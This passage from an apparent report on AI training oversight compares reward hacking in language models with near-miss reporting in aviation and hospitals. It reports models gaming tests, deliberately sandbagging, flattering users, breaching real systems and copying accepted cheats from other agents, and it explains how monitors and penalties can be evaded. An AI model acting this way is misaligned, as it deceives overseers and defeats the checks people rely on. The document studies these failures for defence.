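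Outside reviewers also depend on the developer for information. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto their review, although it removed nothing. METR's reviewers had much wider access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions about risk but cannot check most of the evidence for them.

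In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and to let them help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. These evaluators could review a training environment before a run starts, which would remove most of the delay. But Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company socially, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke.

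Auditors do seem to lack authority, and NASA's safety staff had much the same weakness. METR has still published findings that were unwelcome to Anthropic, so it can evidently find problems, but it may not be able to stop a training run.

It may be unclear who inside a company can restrict a model's use before an audit is complete. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from other hazardous industries to a generic AI developer, reconstructed from public documents. Those documents identify somebody who can widen a model's use before an audit is complete, but nobody with the matching power to narrow it. Code reviewers check changes one at a time, and the documents identify nobody who tracks how the changes together alter the rules on access and sandboxing. A series of changes that each seem acceptable could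 therefore pass every review, even if their combined effect is unsafe. Carlucci and colleagues stress that these roles may exist without being public.

Another of their concerns is a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, given how much an agent can do in that time.

### Reporting deadlines for models still in training

Governments may hear about a problem later than any auditor. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government did not find out until September, at least two months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

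California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, sets a much shorter deadline. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and anyone who has begun to train such a model counts as a developer. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law can therefore apply to an unreleased model, and very probably to one in the late stages of training.

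But most of what an audit of a training run would find does not count as a critical safety incident. The definition mainly concerns death, injury and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that replaces its own tests would not normally qualify. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July probably would not either, since nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt to evade oversight. The quarterly summaries might mention such problems, although Carlucci and colleagues found no publicly named person responsible for preparing the summaries or for reporting incidents.

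The European Union's AI Act may not cover a model that is still in training. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's voluntary code of practice calls for a first report within two days of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach mainly to a research model it had never released, so the Act may not have required a report.

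The deadlines in California and in the European code also start only when the developer learns of an incident, or of its model's part in one, so they don't limit how long the developer can take to notice. If a 15-day deadline had applied to Anthropic's January incident, it would have started in August.

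## What becomes of near-miss reporting?

A near-miss report helps only if someone notices the event, can report it without being punished, and reaches a person who can change the work before the next attempt. American aviation has unusually detailed rules about punishment. Under *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pilots send reports to NASA, which removes their names before the FAA sees anything. The FAA does not use these reports to penalise anyone, unless they reveal a crime or an accident. If it learns of a violation another way, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported an inadvertent mistake within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years.

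Reporting works less well in hospitals. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) describes staff who stay silent because they fear blame, and health systems that receive more reports than they can properly investigate. *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an earlier finding that 76.5% of hospital nurses did not report near misses. Some nurses had come to accept near misses as routine, and some doubted that a report would change anything.

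### When a near miss earns full marks

The closest thing to a near miss in training is when the model cheats inside its test environment and harms nobody. The developer's software can log every such episode, so the record doesn't depend on a witness who may be too frightened or discouraged to report it. But people read very little of the log. Each of the coding runs by Wong and colleagues produced 102,400 answers. A person reading one answer a minute, eight hours a day, would need 213 working days to get through a single run.

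A near miss also affects a model differently from a person. A pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway may be frightened into being more careful next time, even without filing a report. When a model cheats successfully, the next update reinforces the cheat, so the near miss starts to become normal practice before anyone could have reported it.

A single update doesn't establish a habit, though. In the original Qwen runs, cheats took about 80 to 100 steps to outnumber correct answers, which leaves a little time to respond. Aviation's 10-day deadline would be far too slow, because even at 15 minutes per step, a run would complete 960 steps in that time, about twice as many as the slowest rubric experiment needed to reach onset.

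### Reading samples and reading everything

People can review a random sample of episodes, but a sample of 100 will usually miss cheating as rare as it was at the start of the Qwen run, though it would very probably include a cheat once the rate reached 3%. Sampling is therefore better at confirming that cheating has become established than at catching it early.

Automated monitors can read far more. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents' work over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team could read. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had separately reported, which is encouraging but reveals little about cases that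 both missed. A flag also has to lead to action, and OpenAI missed warnings about its agents between May and July 2026.

Those agents were doing ordinary work for employees, but developers use similar methods to review training. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts with tools that summarise text in stages. Some misbehaviour is obvious to any reader. In one evaluation, the model reran unchanged code to try to get a better timing, and wrote "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement" in its notes.

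Anthropic also monitored activity inside the model. *Section 4b*, from the same set of notes, describes a program that periodically sampled transcripts, measured internal activity associated with concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged the transcripts in the top 1%. It then grouped similar transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. This can find strange episodes that nobody thought to search for. But if the program recalculated the top 1% from each new sample, the number of flags would stay about the same even as cheating spread, so a developer would need a fixed threshold to see the trend.

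Monitoring has led to at least one early correction. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model had apparently learned to do this in environments that did mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. This case had all the conditions for a useful near-miss report, although the fix still came after days of training.

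### Flags as information and flags as penalties

A developer can use a flag in two ways. A person can treat it as information, reading the episode and repairing the environment, or the training program can treat it as a penalty and subtract something from the episode's reward. A penalty takes effect at the next update, so it seems to solve the problem of speed.

Penalties can make cheating less rewarding than honesty. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time, with random errors. Cheating then had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. But when they penalised the model using realistic monitors without further refinements, most runs still ended in cheating. Training against a monitor can teach a model to avoid detection. More careful designs did better, and some held cheating in the medical and biography tasks to its level before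 training.

Penalising flags can make them less reliable as evidence. If flags become rarer during a run that doesn't penalise them, the model has probably stopped cheating, or at least has by chance changed how it cheats. If the run does penalise them, the fall could also mean that the monitor no longer catches the cheating. The developer can't tell which from the count alone, and needs a second monitor that was not used in training.

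Flags used only as information still have some influence on the model, because people use them to decide what to do next, but they have much less influence than penalties. A decision about whether to roll back a run passes on at most one bit of information from the monitor, while penalties on every episode in one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs could pass on up to 102,400 bits.

Developers can easily turn a source of information into a penalty by accident. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. If a program did this during training and the interrupted episode scored zero, the alert would also be a penalty. Anthropic modified the version it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion. Its earlier scoring errors, which Redwood Research criticised, had similarly meant that training could penalise the model's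 private reasoning, which had been a source of information.

Aviation keeps the two uses apart by sending reports to NASA instead of the regulator.

### Can a model report its own violations?

OpenAI has tried to build a similar separation into training. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output after its main answer. This output is a report, requested by a system message, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge model scores the report for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so if the model cheats and confesses, it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for confessing. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that the researchers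 used this confession step 25% of the time.

This is more generous than the aviation scheme, which waives penalties only for inadvertent violations. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. They argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, cheating is more likely to earn the first reward. But when the model writes its confession, it can show how it fooled the tests, and the judge can easily check that. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time.

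An OpenAI experiment supports this well. A model was trained to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and its work was scored by a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting violations. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

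Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all answers, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in 20% of answers, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. If it did so in 80% of answers, it would have failed to confess 5.5% of them.

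OpenAI attributes most of the missed violations to confusion, where the model did not realise it had made a mistake or the instructions were ambiguous. Like a nurse who doesn't recognise a near miss, a model cannot report what it has not noticed. The argument about easy honesty is also weaker for subtle violations. When a model reports that nothing went wrong, the judge may have to check the whole answer to verify this, which is often the task the judge was too weak to do.

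Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model much more likely to admit clearly that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction, and made little difference when it had behaved well. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), but most of the apparent failures were borderline. In these, the model admitted that it had given wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below a score that would have stopped its release.

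OpenAI also gave confessions to monitors that normally read a model's reasoning. In many tests, a monitor with confessions did worse than one with the reasoning, although in some the confessions helped. Several of the tests were not an ideal match because they measured whether a hint had influenced the model rather than whether it had done something wrong. A more basic limitation is that a confession answers particular questions, so it may omit problems nobody thought to ask about. The main practical advantage is that the judge needs no labelled examples of violations, so a developer could ask for confessions in every training environment, though OpenAI had not yet done this at scale.

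### How stable is the habit of admitting failure?

Models do not reliably keep admitting failure if training rewards only success. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, first taught a small model to admit when it had failed an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it for 300 steps, rewarding only correct solutions, and repeated the process 20 times with different random seeds. By the end, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures.

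The average changed little, from 67.7% before this training to 62.8% afterwards, with ten runs ending above the starting level and ten below. Training put little overall pressure on the habit, so chance could move it in either direction. Even slight rounding differences, caused by changing how the computer divided up the same calculation, were enough to move the final share anywhere from 18.6% to 84.8%. In the most extreme of eight further tests, Feng and colleagues restored one checkpoint from step 150 and continued training ten times with different random choices. The resulting models admitted between 11.2% and 88.0% of their failures. A developer who measures honesty in one run therefore can't assume that a repeat will turn out similarly.

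This does not count against OpenAI's method, because Feng and colleagues did not directly reward admissions. Another of their experiments suggests that doing so might help. When no rule governed the phrase "Thanks for the question", its frequency ended up anywhere from 0 to 90% across runs. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed answers was a partial remedy. Admission rates then varied much less. With the penalty, the small models solved fewer puzzles, though a larger model solved slightly more.

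Rewards for honesty can be gamed too. When Anthropic used one with Mythos Preview, the model gamed it by piling on disclaimers and caveats. OpenAI's judge scores the accuracy of each admission, so empty caveats should earn less reward.

Some models also confess to things they have not done. *AuditBench* is a set of models that researchers trained to have particular hidden traits. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models without that training about four of these traits. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases, and two Qwen models in 0% to 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that confession rates in 14 models with planted quirks varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model without a planted quirk made up a specific, alarming confession whose details came largely from the question.

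False confessions could easily outnumber real ones while cheating is still rare. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 episodes and confesses to 90 of those cheats. If it also confesses falsely in 2.5% of honest episodes, it will make about 250 false confessions, and only 27% of all its confessions will be true. If it confesses falsely in 20% of honest episodes, about 4% of its confessions will be true. Hospitals already struggle to investigate the reports they get. Because people could not investigate every confession, a developer would need to use confessions as a first filter or watch for a change in their overall rate.

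### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, despite a prior warning from people. The update turned out to be highly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy in combination, much as the *Herald* lost its safety margin. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

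Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update, known internally as HH, made the model too quick to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

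OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. According to four employees, those users were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers relied on the favourable results rather than a vague impression that conflicted with them.

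But the user trial was a poor check for flattery. Users' approval had helped push the model toward it during training, and the trial measured users' approval again, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. The testers' impression was stronger evidence than it seemed because it came from a different source.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours, so the reversal was complete about five days after the first users received the update. This was faster than corrections in the space shuttle programme, but hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week.

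The testers could report their concerns, and the people who heard them had the authority and the time to stop the release. The concerns did not stop it because OpenAI had no rule that let a qualitative concern outweigh good test results. OpenAI has since promised to block releases on such concerns even when test results are good, and to test for sycophancy.

The reversal also left some of the sycophancy in place. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which chief executive Sam Altman had also described as too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The correction came in August, about five months after those emails, when OpenAI replaced GG as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating.

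## Can norms and safety culture hold back a system that learns in hours?

Norms work among people because somebody is nearly always around to enforce them. A mechanic who keeps skipping a check has to do it in front of colleagues every day. Rasmussen thought that even a safety campaign works only while it keeps countering the pressures of cost and workload. When an AI system is trained, the reward shapes its behaviour at every step, so occasional correction lets cheating grow in between.

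### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

The usual defence against reward hacking is to charge the model for changing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the quantity that training then tries to maximise, averaged over prompts and answers:

r − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π is the current model, and π_ref is a reference model, often the one that reinforcement learning started from. KL is the divergence between them in nats, and β sets the penalty per nat. In practice, the program often estimates the divergence token by token, as the log of the current model's probability for that token minus the log of the reference model's. The penalty applies at every update, even if nobody has recognised a cheat.

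The penalty can be too weak to prevent cheating. Suppose the model has no chance of solving a puzzle honestly, and cheating earns one point more than failing. If training fully maximises the quantity above, it multiplies the odds of cheating on that puzzle by e^(1/β). The Qwen model in the earlier experiments cheated in 0.09% of its answers before training. With β at 0.1, its odds of cheating would grow about 22,000-fold, and it would cheat 95% of the time. Keeping cheating below half would require β above roughly 0.14, and a penalty that strong would hold back a rare honest skill just as much. The penalty helps more on puzzles the model can already solve, because training preserves the original ratio of cheats to correct answers when both earn the same reward.

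Experiments have been similarly discouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to satisfy a judge model, with no penalty and with four penalty strengths (β) from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every setting, as measured by a stronger judge model not used in training. Golechha and colleagues tried β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02 on four open models, which learned to cheat in most of these settings.

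Golechha and colleagues also found that, with the highest penalty, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model still cheated but more often wrote reasoning in which it appeared to solve the problem properly. This is possibly because the starting model rarely wrote about cheating, so discussing the cheat openly added to the penalty. A penalty meant to restrain the model could therefore make its reasoning less useful to a monitor.

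*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from a different restraint, which steers training toward solutions where small changes to the weights make little difference, because the reward tends to be more accurate there. The paper also found that resetting the reference model during training kept the reward more accurate. But after each reset, earlier changes no longer count against the model, so the standard moves with the behaviour, as NASA's standard for foam loss did.

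### Alignment training alongside task training

The penalty treats all change alike, whereas a workplace norm distinguishes cutting corners from getting better at the job. Developers try to teach that distinction with alignment training environments. In one kind that Anthropic describes, staff add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible to finish, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. These episodes push against corner-cutting in every update whose batch includes some of them.

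In August 2026 Anthropic reported evidence that alignment environments can substantially reduce reward hacking. The following month it published figures for a related habit, biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it carry on with its task. Mythos 5 had done this when it attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through that model's reinforcement learning and continued training it with more alignment environments. It then tested the models in 12 simulated scenarios, scoring biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better:

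| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint midway through training | 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

This is fairly good evidence, since both later models started from the same checkpoint. But it appears to rest on one run of each kind, and another model did the scoring.

The counter-pressure can also weaken without anyone deciding to reduce it. Suppose a training run draws equally on 1,000 environments, 50 of them for alignment. If the developer adds 500 ordinary environments a week and no new alignment ones, the alignment share falls from 5% to 2% in three weeks.

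Developers can also do alignment training before task training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* compares several ways of doing this, using test scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on examples of the model resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model thinking through its values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well.

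Those gains seem to last, at least under mild conditions. Anthropic gave copies of a small model different amounts of this early training, then put them all through reinforcement learning, and the better-aligned copies kept their lead throughout. But the environments it chose were meant to make models harmless, so the reward did not work against the early training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the lead would survive a reward that did.

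A developer can also try to repair a model afterwards. In another experiment from August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released model. The best solution needed just over 2,000 training examples. A run with 15-minute steps would complete 240 steps in 60 hours, enough for cheating to take hold in many of the experiments described earlier. Anthropic did not test whether the repair survives extensive further training on other tasks, so a developer might have to repeat it.

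### Inoculation prompting

A developer who can't stop a model from cheating during training can try to limit what else it learns from cheating. Inoculation prompting gives the model permission to cheat, in the hope that it will not come to treat breaking rules as part of its character.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this remedy after finding that cheating in Anthropic's coding environments led to wider misalignment. Their inoculated models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* notes that preventing the cheating and adding varied safety training also worked in MacDiarmid's study.

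Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained it five times with each version of the prompt, on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. One inoculating prompt included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The inoculated models learned to cheat but scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute team led by Golechha found no measurable benefit in its own models, so the method may not work everywhere.

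Jose and Stastny then asked whether a developer could give the model the same message in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model seemed to adopt this view and maintained it even in debate. But when it learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than uninoculated models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. It also learned to cheat sooner, within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run.

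The message worked when it was in the prompt for every episode but failed when the model had learned it beforehand. Timing may not be the only reason, as Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character. In a separate test, documents that created a new association did shape what the model learned later. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the beliefs a model expresses before training starts.

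Inoculation prompting acts at every training update, but it does not slow the cheating and can speed it up. It is like a company permitting a shortcut so that its employees do not get used to breaking rules. This may protect their honesty, but the shortcut still reduces the safety margin.

### How fast do agents pick up norms from each other?

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so a bad habit can spread among them without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments, with the design and predictions of each preregistered. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each model session once for every round it played. About 80% ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

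Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong answer in its visible tests, so correct code always failed. Its instructions were to give the tests no special treatment, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software marked each submission accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not.

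Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained:

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

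The 44% in the first row is surprisingly high compared with the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced a similar difference in an earlier experiment to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the lone agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

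The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, unlabelled. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of that gap could have other causes, such as some problems leading to more cheating than others, but the experiments that controlled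 the record make copying the most likely main cause.

Good norms could spread as quickly under the right conditions. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when an unlabelled record contained a single cheat. A chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut that to 12 of 80, and a second warning cut it to 2. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

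A warning had to come early, though. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance only lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But even a rejected cheat shows the next agent how to do it, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats also cheated.

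Honest agents also had to speak up, because their work set a discouraging example: the test was faulty, and correct code always failed it. When agents saw that six honest teammates had failed, 14% cheated, while none did when the record was empty. Honest code usually passes in ordinary work, so good examples should be more persuasive there than they were here.

The bad norm did not last long without the record. When Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% if the first problem had shown them an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. A developer could therefore clear this kind of drift by starting new sessions, unless the cheats had entered a shared memory or training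 data. Vaid does not settle whether cheats stored there would do lasting damage.

### The norms of the people who run the training

People still choose the penalties, the environments and the prompts, and their standards can drift too. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that AI companies show the same four mechanisms that came before the loss of *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The mechanisms are pressure to produce, past success treated as proof of safety, warnings that do not reach the people who decide, and overseers who lose their independence.

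*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues by analogy. The signs of drift it cites include public resignations by safety researchers and safety policies that companies write and enforce themselves, but it concedes that the same facts fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. The three accidents are also among the best-documented failures available, so they can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. The paper proposes a useful test for future work, comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies. The changes should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, and competitive events if they are drifting.

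Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe how oversight might weaken even if the models behave well. They reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm through scheming. In their scenario, teams first give a model low-risk work such as code review and documentation. It does well, so they allow it more autonomy and check it less. Eventually it writes most of the new software, and nobody understands the code well enough to notice when something has gone wrong.

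Barrett and colleagues, who are safety engineers, judge this highly plausible without robust oversight. They did not measure how closely anyone at Google checks a model's work.

People's norms may change slowly, but a model can build up a reassuring record very fast, so trust that took NASA years to build up could form in a week. A fleet of coding agents might finish 1,000 tasks in a morning without a failure, which would impress most managers. But that record rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the agents then do 10,000 tasks a day, there could still be 30 failures a day, and more if the new tasks are harder.

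Anthropic has documented a decision that looks very much like a step in such a drift. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included early alignment environments, which weak evidence suggested were making the model lazy. The second left them out and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose the second version. Each reason for the choice seemed acceptable at the time, but together they led Anthropic to remove from training a pressure against drift.

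By September 2026 Anthropic was reasonably confident that this had been a mistake and had probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned compared with its newer models. One decision can't establish a trend. The company also changed its mind because of new safety evidence, which would count as learning under the proposed test. But it published that conclusion only after Mythos 5 had attacked real systems.

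## What happens when agents find shortcuts while they work, without retraining?

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, but its behaviour can still change while it works. An AI agent usually works in a loop. It tries something, reads the result and uses what it has read so far to choose its next step. Improvement through trial and feedback during a task, with no change to the weights, is called in-context optimisation. A coding agent does this when it runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the bug. The same process can lead it to delete the test, which removes the error message without fixing the bug.

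The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that researchers often call this process in-context reinforcement learning. Like ordinary reinforcement learning, it can lead to reward hacking. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on coding models, credits the idea of in-context reward hacking to 2024 papers by McKee-Reid, Pan and their colleagues. In this kind of reward hacking, the model keeps revising its work to satisfy vague or partly wrong feedback, and departs from the behaviour it learned in training. An agent that writes social media posts, for example, might see which of its earlier posts got the most attention and make each new one angrier than the last.

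*COBALT* tested coding models on problems with incorrect test cases. The models could revise their code after seeing the test results, but could not edit the tests. Even the latest models reward-hacked in a considerable number of cases. Training on examples with faulty feedback prevented some but not all of this.

How far a shortcut spreads depends on where the agent stores it. A shortcut stored only in the current session disappears when the session ends. But many agents carry notes from one task to the next, and some can read other agents' notes.

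Shortcuts can spread much faster when agents share notes. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular shortcut during a task. If they work separately, about one finds it and the others gain nothing. If they can read one another's notes, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it in the first round of tasks, and then all 1,000 can use it in the second. Training usually spreads a shortcut more gradually.

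### Experiments with memory

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play the word-guessing game Wordle. They left the answer in a hidden file that the model could find by searching a simulated computer. Software recorded a hack whenever a model opened the file. Each model played ten games in a row, remembering all the earlier ones, and did this 20 times.

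Two of the five models never cheated in this experiment. The other three often played several games before they first opened the file, and after that they almost always cheated again. Roth and colleagues call the habit addictive. A simpler explanation is that these models now had the answer's location in memory.

In other experiments, the same researchers found that most models cheated more as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and two models even cheated less.

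A model's behaviour with one loophole also did not reliably predict its behaviour with another. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 never opened a hidden answer file in the main benchmark, but it exploited planted software bugs in 28% of its runs.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested agents that remember which actions earned good feedback. The researchers wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. No model behaved unsafely without the record, but models that had it sometimes repeated what had earned good feedback when it was not what the person needed. Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, the test shows what a misleading memory can do, but not how often agents would develop one on their own.

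Agents may find shortcuts fairly readily. *TAME* (2026) describes findings by Shao and colleagues that agents pursuing a score tend to erode their initial safety constraints, even when all their tasks are harmless. Privacy and fairness suffered too. The paper also proposes a more selective memory, which reduced the problem without hurting the agent's work.

*ANCHOR* (2026) describes the problem mathematically. The agent chooses the actions with the highest expected score given its memory, but the user wants those with the highest true value. The two may differ, and each new memory can increase the difference.

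### Why tests before release miss this

When an agent drifts without retraining, its weights stay the same, so a tester who loads a fresh copy of the model sees the original behaviour. Comparing checkpoints, which is a good way to detect drift in training, would therefore not reveal this drift.

Tests before release also tend to be short, and they often start with an empty memory. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a shortcut in each task and always uses it from then on. A tester who erases the memory after every task will see cheating in about 10% of tasks, however long the test is. Among agents that keep their memories, about 65% will be cheating by the tenth task.

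*SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that update themselves, compares each agent before and after a series of updates. It tests for misalignment that comes from the updating itself, under realistic pressure and feedback from users, without an attacker. A developer could do the same before release by testing an agent, letting it build up a memory, and then testing it again.

That would help, but it would cover only the memories the developer thought to create. If 1,000 companies use the same agent, each with its own memory, they will soon have 1,000 agents that behave somewhat differently, so somebody has to monitor them while they work.

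People correcting this kind of drift can at least erase a memory much faster than they can retrain a model. In the controlled experiments on the spread of cheating, starting fresh sessions mostly removed the habit. OpenAI accidentally did something similar in July 2026, but the behaviour came back within about a day.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

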